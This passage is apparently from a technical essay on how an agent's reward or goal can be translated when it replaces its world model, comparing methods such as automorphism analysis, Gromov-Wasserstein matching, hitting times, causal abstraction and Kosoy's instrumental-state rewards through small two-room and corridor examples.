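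An observation that differed between the rooms and kept its meaning would let the agent match the old rooms to the new ones. The agent could also use its current position. If it is in x and knows which new room it is in, it has matched one pair of rooms, and that determines the other matches. Both methods use information that is not in the transition probabilities.

The swap is an example of an automorphism, a rearrangement of a model's states that leaves its transitions and labels unchanged. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) shows how automorphisms also create ambiguity in image translation. CycleGAN learns to translate images from one collection into the style of another, such as MR scans into CT scans, without paired examples. It trains one neural network for each direction. The translated images should be distributed like the real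 ones, and translating an image there and back should return the original.

Moriakov and colleagues prove that if a translation meets both requirements perfectly, applying any automorphism before it gives another that does too. Any two perfect translations differ by exactly one automorphism, so there are as many perfect translations as automorphisms.

The same reasoning gives a condition for a reward's preferences to translate uniquely between world models. Suppose h and k both match new states one-to-one with old ones and preserve transitions and labels, including the starting distribution. Reversing h and then applying k gives an automorphism a of the old model, so k = a∘h. The old reward R̄ becomes R̄∘h when translated along h and R̄∘a∘h when translated along k. Exact maps preserve policy orderings, so these two rewards express the same preferences if and only if R̄ and R̄∘a do. Every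 automorphism a of the old model gives an exact match a∘h. When an exact match exists, the translated preferences are therefore unique if and only if every automorphism of the old model leaves the agent's old preferences unchanged.

The condition applies to preferences, so an automorphism can change the reward's numbers by potential shaping without causing ambiguity. It is still demanding: if the agent in the two-room world is equally likely to start in either room, it rules out any preference for one room over the other. The only three sets of preferences that satisfy it are favouring switching, favouring staying, and being indifferent to everything.

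Whether a goal in the old corridor has a unique translation into an exact copy depends on whether the actions "left" and "right" may be swapped. If they keep their meanings, the corridor's only automorphism leaves every cell in place, so every goal has a unique translation. If they may be swapped, reversing the corridor is also an automorphism unless the agent can tell the two ends apart. For an agent that sees only whether there is a wall beside it, the goal of being at either end therefore has a unique translation, but the goal of being at the right end does not.

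A unique match may still be the wrong one. Suppose "switch" fails 1% of the time in x and 2% of the time in y under the old model. After more experience, the agent revises these estimates to 2% in x and 1% in y. The failure rates now distinguish the rooms, and the only exact match sends the new x to the old y. De Blanc's total is 0 for this match and 0.014 for the one that leaves the rooms in place, so the method swaps the rooms, and a small correction to the model reverses the agent's goal.

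Moriakov and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. When CycleGAN translated a collection of images into itself, it sometimes learned to rearrange the images instead of leaving each one unchanged. One remedy is to penalise a translation for changing an image, but this makes sense only if both collections contain the same kind of image, and the penalty has to be weak if they differ substantially. Moriakov and colleagues show that with a weak penalty, unwanted translations can score almost as well as the intended one. To compute the penalty in an ontological crisis, the agent would need to know how far each new state is from each old one, which is what it is trying to find out.

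### Comparing distances within each model

In their survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) describe the cost of moving weight between states as a modelling choice that shapes what an algorithm treats as similar. No such cost is given when two models have different states.

The Gromov-Wasserstein distance needs only distances within each space, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) explains. It looks for a matching under which states that are close together in one model go to states that are close together in the other. A common use is to match points on two three-dimensional shapes. Let d₀(i, j) be the distance between old states i and j, and d₁(k, l) the distance between new states k and l. A matching u assigns a weight u(i, k) to each pair of an old and a new state, so that each state's weights add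 up to its share of the total. The squared distance between the models is then

the minimum over u of the sum of |d₀(i, j) − d₁(k, l)|² × u(i, k) × u(j, l)

In the two-room example, if the distance between rooms is the number of steps between them and each room has half the weight, matching each room with itself gives a sum of 0. Matching each room equally with both gives 0.5, so the method doesn't collapse. But swapping the rooms also gives 0, because x is as far from y as y is from x. In the corridors, every matching has a mirror image with the same sum, so distances within the models aren't enough to distinguish the right end from the left.

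Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, used this distance to train a simulated robot to imitate a robot with a different body. They compared how the two policies distribute their time over states and actions, and rewarded the imitator for making the two distributions alike. The imitator saw a single demonstration and was not told which of its states matched the expert's. An agent solved a mirror-image version of the expert's maze, and a cart learned to swing a pole upright from a demonstration by a pendulum, although the cart's states and actions have five dimensions and the pendulum's have three.

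The method was less reliable when a two-legged walker imitated a running cheetah. Depending on the random seed, the walker learned to run forwards or backwards. Fickinger and colleagues had expected this, because they prove that the distance is zero whenever a one-to-one matching preserves all the distances within the two models. Running backwards reproduces the distances in the cheetah's run as well as running forwards does. They suggest trying several seeds to find an optimal policy, but recognising it requires knowing which direction the walker should run.

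Comparing models this way also requires choosing a distance within each model. Fickinger and colleagues used straight-line distance between the numbers that describe states and actions, and their method ignores the order in which the agent visits states. Jiang, Tavakoli and Zhao (2022), in *Hitting time for Markov decision process*, object that it isn't clear what the distance between two actions should be. They replace straight-line distance with the hitting time, which is the expected number of steps before an agent that starts from one state-action pair first reaches another. At each step, the agent has a probability of 1 − γ of restarting from its starting distribution, which keeps the hitting time finite for every pair the policy ever visits.

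Jiang and colleagues compute their distances from the dynamics, without rewards or observations. They prove that two models are at distance zero exactly when a one-to-one matching of state-action pairs preserves all hitting times and the share of time the agent spends at each pair. The swap in the two-room world preserves both if the agent picks actions at random and is equally likely to start in either room.

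Hitting times can differ between the two directions along a corridor, but the difference comes from the policy. If the agent always steps right, it takes longer to get from the right end to the left than the other way round. If the agent is equally likely to start in any cell, changing the new policy from "always step right" to "always step left" gives the mirror image of the earlier matching at the same distance. So the agent would have to decide which new policy corresponds to its old one before it could use hitting times to tell the ends apart.

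More detailed comparisons have the same symmetry. *Weisfeiler-Lehman meets Gromov-Wasserstein* (2022) defines a version of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance for Markov chains that compares where each state leads after k steps as well as the distances between states. Swapping the rooms preserves both. If the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is computed from other pairwise costs instead of distances, it may be zero between spaces that don't match one-to-one, as long as both match a third space that preserves their costs, according to *Gromov-Wasserstein-like Distances in the Gaussian Mixture Models Space* (2023).

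In *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019) use examples of other tasks to narrow down the possible matches. Their method learns from demonstrations by two agents, such as a human and a robot, who both walk, run and jump. It searches for a single map that preserves optimal behaviour and the transitions along it in every task, then uses that map to translate a new task. Each additional task can rule out some of the remaining maps. In the two-room world, one example of going to the same room in both models would rule out either the identity or the swap. But the method needs paired demonstrations, and whoever pairs them must already know what counts as the same task in both models. An agent in an ontological crisis can use this method only if it has already translated some of its other goals.

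## Whether any measure can avoid choosing a correspondence

Each method so far has needed something besides the two models' transition probabilities to settle which new states answer to which old ones. In the corridor, four approximate homomorphisms tied, the bisimulation metric took its matching from the candidate reward, and matching by observations worked only because the agent could see the ends. These could be separate failures of separate methods, but they also fit a general argument. In it, a correspondence is any map, relation or shared vocabulary that links the states of two models:

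1. We can compare two rewards only on a common domain.
2. If the models have different states, a correspondence has to supply that domain.
3. A correspondence needs labels, a demand that the map be nearly invertible, or someone's stipulation.
4. None of these is neutral. Reward labels presuppose the comparison. Observations and dynamics leave ties and omit whatever they don't register. A stipulation is itself the verdict about which states count as the same.
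5. The measured distance therefore reflects a choice that someone made before measuring it.

### Comparing rewards without a common domain

Some comparisons need no common domain. For example, we can calculate the highest return possible under each reward from the left end of its corridor, and compare the results, 7.29 and 6.56. But such figures don't show what goal a reward sets. Suppose the agent in the two-room world is equally likely to start in either room. A reward for being in x and a reward for being in y then have the same best return (9.5), the same worst return (0.5) and the same returns in between, although the goals are opposites.

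Two goals disagree only if they rank some pair of options differently, so both have to rank the same options. The first premise is therefore right about preferences. But the options could be policies, or anything else that exists in both models, instead of states. This suggests a way around the second premise.

### Ranking policies on histories

The corridor agent keeps its two actions and three observations (left end, right end, neither) when it changes models. A history is the list of the agent's actions and observations so far, and a policy can base the next action on the history instead of the state. Majeed and Hutter define policies this way and treat every history as a separate state. Their histories also include past rewards, which we have to leave out because the agent doesn't yet have a reward for the new corridor.

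The policy "walk right until the right end comes into view, then keep stepping right" can be followed in both corridors. Each reward, together with its own model, gives every such policy an expected return. These returns rank the policies for each reward, so we can compare the two rankings without matching cells in one corridor to cells in the other.

The trouble is that an expected return depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its goal. Suppose the goal is to be at the right end in both corridors, and the agent starts at the left end:

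| Plan | Old corridor | New corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Right three times, then left and right in turn | 3.84 | 0 |
| Right four times, then left for ever | 1.39 | 0.66 |

In the old corridor, three steps right bring the agent to the end, and pacing then earns a reward at every second step. In the new corridor, the same plan always turns back one cell short of the end. The other plan wastes a step against the wall in the old corridor, but that extra step takes the agent to the end of the new one. The ranking of the two plans flips, although the agent's goal has not changed.

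This can make a distance misleading. As before, we divide each policy's return by the range of returns in its corridor, subtract, and take the range of the differences. After three steps right, the agent sees the right end in the old corridor but not in the new one, so a policy can act differently in the two. One policy stays if it sees the right end at that point and otherwise walks back. It earns the maximum in the old corridor and nothing in the new one. Another policy walks back if it sees the right end and otherwise keeps stepping right. It earns the maximum in the new corridor but only a tenth of the maximum in the old one. The distance is therefore 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, where complete opposites are 2 apart. A reward of zero everywhere is only 1 away from the old goal, so by this measure the agent's values would change less if it gave up its goal than if it kept it.

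To remove the effect of beliefs, we would have to evaluate both goals in the same corridor, which requires the translation we were trying to avoid.

The method does work if both models predict the same observations for every policy. If room x turns out to be two rooms that look and behave alike, the pullback of the old reward gives every history-based policy the same return as before, so the distance is zero. The two agents in *Natural Latents* are in a similar position, since they agree on every observable but use different latent variables. So the second premise is too strong for an agent that has only redescribed its world. Such an agent needs shared actions and observations to compare the rewards, not a map between states. But most agents that replace a model have also learned something new about what will happen.

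### Rewards for states that an experiment could tell apart

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) develops a related idea that separates beliefs from values. Kosoy attaches rewards to "instrumental states". An instrumental state specifies how likely each observation is after any sequence of actions and earlier observations. We can calculate one for every state in every model from that model's probabilities. A reward on instrumental states therefore applies to any model with the same actions and observations, and Kosoy calls such rewards "automatically defined in all ontologies".

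The reward must be continuous and affine, so a fifty-fifty mixture of two instrumental states has the average of their rewards. No observation could distinguish such a mixture from a coin toss between the two states. Kosoy proves that these rewards are exactly the ones an agent can estimate by experiment. An experiment is a policy that is certain to stop, together with a bounded score that depends on what the agent has done and seen when it stops. The expected score is the reward of the state where the experiment began.

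This differs from rewarding the agent for what it sees. In one of Kosoy's examples, a paperclip maker works levers on a closed box that contains scrap metal and machinery. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this sets off the machinery and ruins the paperclips. The agent therefore does best by keeping the shutter closed most of the time and making paperclips it can't see. In another example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. When it finds out, its reward for putting a gold ball in a particular bin may change, but its goal stays the same.

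An agent that had a reward of this kind from the start would avoid the crisis as long as it kept its sensors and actions. De Blanc's agent instead has a reward for the four cells of a particular corridor. None of the new cells shares an instrumental state with those four, because the agent can always discover the corridor's length by walking from end to end. The agent therefore has to extend its reward to instrumental states that the old reward didn't cover. De Blanc describes a similar task, in which an agent has a single model with utilities for only some of its states and must generalise to the rest.

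More than one experiment fits the old goal:

| Experiment | Old cells that score 1 | New cells that score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step left, then right; score 1 if the right end is in view | 4 | E |
| Step left twice; score 1 if the left end is not in view | 4 | D and E |
| Step left three times; score 1 if the left end first comes into view on the third step | 4 | D |

All three measure the old goal perfectly in the old corridor. In the new one, the resulting goals are being at the right end, being in either of the last two cells, and standing one step short of the end, which is de Blanc's less plausible suggestion. Kosoy recognises that the extension isn't unique and leaves the choice for future research. One option is the affine function that varies least, but Kosoy expects several functions to tie under the natural measures of variation. Another is de Blanc's translation, though Kosoy sees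 no reason it should satisfy the affine condition.

Instrumental states also cannot represent some concerns, as the fourth premise implies. Two states that no experiment could distinguish must have the same reward. Kosoy discusses what this means for a bodyguard robot that may have to block a bullet with its own body. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after it is destroyed, all the states that follow count as one state with one reward, whether or not the person it was guarding survives.

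### Choosing the simplest translation

Kosoy also suggests using Occam's razor. The agent could adopt the extension with the shortest description, or average over many extensions and give more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Each description would be a computer program that specifies the experiment's policy and score. The third premise's list is incomplete because it leaves out simplicity.

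A preference for simplicity rules out some absurd translations. For example, the agent could count the cells, then score the right end if there are four and the left end otherwise. This rule fits the old corridor perfectly but reverses the goal in the new one. In any ordinary programming language, it needs a longer program than the experiments in the table do.

Simplicity helps less with the serious candidates. The experiment that leads to E and the one that leads to D and E each take two steps and check one observation. Which program is shorter depends on whether the language can express "right end in view" or "left end not in view" more briefly. Kosoy measures length relative to a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the machine changes program lengths by at most a constant, but that constant may be larger than the difference in length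 between two short programs.

In the two-room world without observations, the choice of language can determine which rooms are matched. If both models list the rooms as x, y, the program "match them in order" matches each room to itself. If the new model lists them as y, x, the same program swaps them and reverses the agent's goal. A language that treated the rooms alike would give both matches equal weight. The average of the two translated rewards would then be ½ in both rooms, so the agent would have no preference between them.

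*ontology identification* discusses simplicity in the choice of models instead of maps. Programmers would give the agent a rich causal language with objects and categories, and hope that the simplest model that predicted its observations already contained diamond as a category they could look up. If this worked, the language would supply a label shared by old and new models. The language's designer would then have influenced what the agent could easily care about.

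A comment on *implications of automated ontology identification* raises a different objection about a "reporter", a program that answers people's questions by translating from an AI predictor's internal model. If the predictor is very large and sophisticated, a direct translation may also have to be complicated, so a strong simplicity requirement could exclude it.

The same dependence arises when an algorithm learns a reward in one environment and an agent uses it in another. Skalse and colleagues note that if the two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward will depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some answers over others.

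### Causal abstraction as a stricter test

We could admit fewer candidate maps instead of weighting them. Causal abstraction is a theory of when one causal model is a faithful simplification of another. A causal model consists of variables and equations that determine each variable from other variables or from background factors outside the model. An intervention overrides a variable's equation and sets the variable directly.

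Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, start from a definition by Rubenstein and colleagues called exact transformation. It uses one map between the states of the two models and another between their interventions. We can intervene in the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and carry it out in the simpler model. Both routes must lead to the same probabilities. Beckers and Halpern show that this relates some models they regard as significantly different, because a convenient choice of probabilities or of the intervention map can hide the differences. They therefore add conditions:

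| Test | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Uniform transformation | The match can't depend on a convenient distribution of background factors |
| Abstraction | The map between states determines the map between interventions |
| Strong abstraction | The simpler model allows every possible intervention |
| Constructive abstraction | Each variable of the simpler model summarises its own separate group of detailed variables |

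*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) also calls exact transformation "arguably too flexible". *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) explains that when several detailed states are equally probable, a map can rearrange them and still qualify as an exact transformation, even if the rearrangement has no causal meaning.

The stricter tests help with one earlier failure. An agent revised its estimates of how often "switch" fails in each room, and the only correspondence that then matched the transition probabilities exactly was one that swapped the rooms. In a causal model, background factors can determine whether "switch" fails. The revision then changes the distribution of those factors but not the equations, so mapping each room to itself passes every test in the table.

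But swapping the rooms also passes every test. The agent remains in its current room if it chooses to stay or the switch fails, and moves to the other room if the switch succeeds. This rule still holds after we exchange the rooms and their background factors, and setting the room to x in one model then corresponds to setting it to y in the other. The two models match under every intervention, so no intervention can determine whether to swap the rooms.

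In the corridor, the tests are too strict to accept any of the four approximate maps, because each map gets one move wrong. If we tolerate one wrong move, all four pass.

How strict a test is also depends on which interventions we allow. In Beckers and Halpern's voting example, 99 people vote on a proposition after a campaign chooses which of its two advertisements to run. A simpler model replaces the voters with three groups of 33 that react to advertisements in the same way. This model is an exact transformation if we can intervene only on the advertisements. If we could also set one person's vote, it would be unclear which intervention on a group matched it. Beckers and Halpern say that what counts as an inessential difference is partly subjective and may depend on the application. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) likewise identifies their "strong" version by the set of interventions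 it allows in the simpler model.

Researchers who interpret neural networks face the same problem with maps. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss a network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't find groups of neurons that corresponded to these steps until they rotated the space of the neurons' activity, which redescribes the activity in new variables. Geiger and colleagues therefore say that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of admissible redescriptions.

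If that class has no limits, the test becomes worthless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, some map perfectly aligns any algorithm with any deep neural network. In its experiments, even untrained networks with random weights aligned almost perfectly with the algorithms. The paper recommends linear maps when there is reason to think the network represents the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers may have to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, which brings back the question of how to measure complexity.

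A perfect fit may not be what we want. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that gives the wrong answer for one pair of inputs. An algorithm with this error built in fits the network perfectly, but the correct algorithm may explain it better, because it lets us describe the wrong answer as a mistake. Similarly, when an agent replaces a slightly inaccurate model, the best translation of its goal may have to treat some differences between the old and new models as errors and others as real changes, and a measure of fit doesn't distinguish them.

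Causal abstraction can thus reject a proposed correspondence, but it doesn't produce one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) says in one of its examples that the alignment between algorithm and network is stipulated, and holds only if it doesn't violate the network's causal laws.

### Reporting the whole range

We could also report the distance under every admissible correspondence rather than choose one. This has a precedent in econometrics, where Charles Manski and others describe the range of answers the data allow instead of adding assumptions until only one is left. Skalse and colleagues follow this approach in their work on learning rewards from behaviour.

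In the two-room world without observations, both matches are admissible. The table gives the L2 STARC distance from the old reward of 1 in x to four candidates:

| New reward | Rooms stay in place | Rooms swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in x | 0 | 2 |
| 1 in y | 2 | 0 |
| 1 for every switch | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0 everywhere | 1 | 1 |

The range from 0 to 2 covers the whole scale, so it doesn't show whether the agent has kept its goal or reversed it. The other two distances don't depend on the correspondence, so reporting a range for them is as informative as reporting a single number.

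To choose a reward, the agent needs a rule for comparing ranges of possible distances. If it minimises the largest distance, it chooses a reward of 0 everywhere and gives up its goal. If it minimises the smallest, the reward that keeps its goal ties with the one that reverses it. If it minimises the average with equal weights, all three rewards tie at 1.

Extra information can narrow the range of distances. If "left" and "right" keep their meanings in the corridor, only two of the four approximate maps remain. One translates the old goal into being in E, and the other into being in D or E. Measured by range of returns, a reward in E alone is then between 0 and 0.53 from the old goal, and so is a reward in both D and E. A reward in D alone is between 1.28 and 1.81 away, so the agent can reject it under either map.

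Minimising the largest distance is still risky. A reward of 1 in E and 0.5 in D is at most 0.28 from the old goal, so its largest distance is smaller than that of either translated goal, although neither map produces it. *Ontology identification* advises that an agent ask its programmers, especially if the possible matches call for different strategies, rather than optimise a mixture of the matches as if it were merely uncertain which was right. A range of distances is useful for this because it shows when the agent has reason to ask.

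### When the choice makes no difference

According to the fifth premise, the measured distance reflects a prior choice of correspondence. One reply is that the choice is harmless if every admissible correspondence gives the same result. Skalse and colleagues make this idea precise for reward learning. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and g(R) the result someone wants to compute from R, such as an optimal policy. The data are sufficient if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g, even if the rewards differ.

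We can apply the same test to correspondences. If they all translate the old goal into rewards that express the same preferences, the distance between the translated reward and any candidate (measured by range of returns, for example) doesn't depend on which correspondence we use. As we saw earlier, exact matches all yield the same preferences only if every automorphism of the old model preserves the agent's preferences.

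Some applications need less agreement. In the corridor, "always step right" is an optimal policy whether the translated goal is to be in E alone or in either D or E. An agent that only has to act can follow this policy without deciding between the two goals. This may stop working if circumstances change, such as when something blocks the way into E. An agent with the first goal can then no longer achieve it, while an agent with the second still can by being in D.

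Agreement also depends on which correspondences are admissible. If every map from new states to old ones were allowed, some would send all the new states to a single old one, and an agent that cared where it was would become indifferent to its location. To prevent this, someone has to exclude some maps. This prior choice may be uncontroversial, as when the agent's sensors haven't changed or it knows which room it is in, and in such cases the fifth premise is true but matters little.

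The discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification* raises the same issue about learning a translation from examples. Suppose a system learned the translation from a narrow set of human answers to objective questions, and translating correctly requires an understanding of human values. The issue is where the information about values came from, if it wasn't in the answers. One commenter replies that it came from the assumption that there is a true decision boundary to find.

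Another reply is that every distance does depend on a choice, but a measure relative to a stated purpose is enough. Suppose a warehouse uses the corridor agent to collect parcels from a hatch in the right-hand wall. Given this purpose, E corresponds to cell 4, and the warehouse can then measure how far any proposed reward departs from what it needs. It doesn't matter that the cells would correspond differently under another purpose.

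The reply works for the warehouse because the hatch is in the same wall whatever model the agent uses. The agent has no similarly fixed standard for judging a translation, since its only purpose is the goal it has to translate. It could defer to the people whose purpose it serves, but it would then have to recognise them in its new model. *Ontology identification* describes a hypothetical agent that identifies its programmers as things made of carbon atoms, but whose new model contains only quantum fields.
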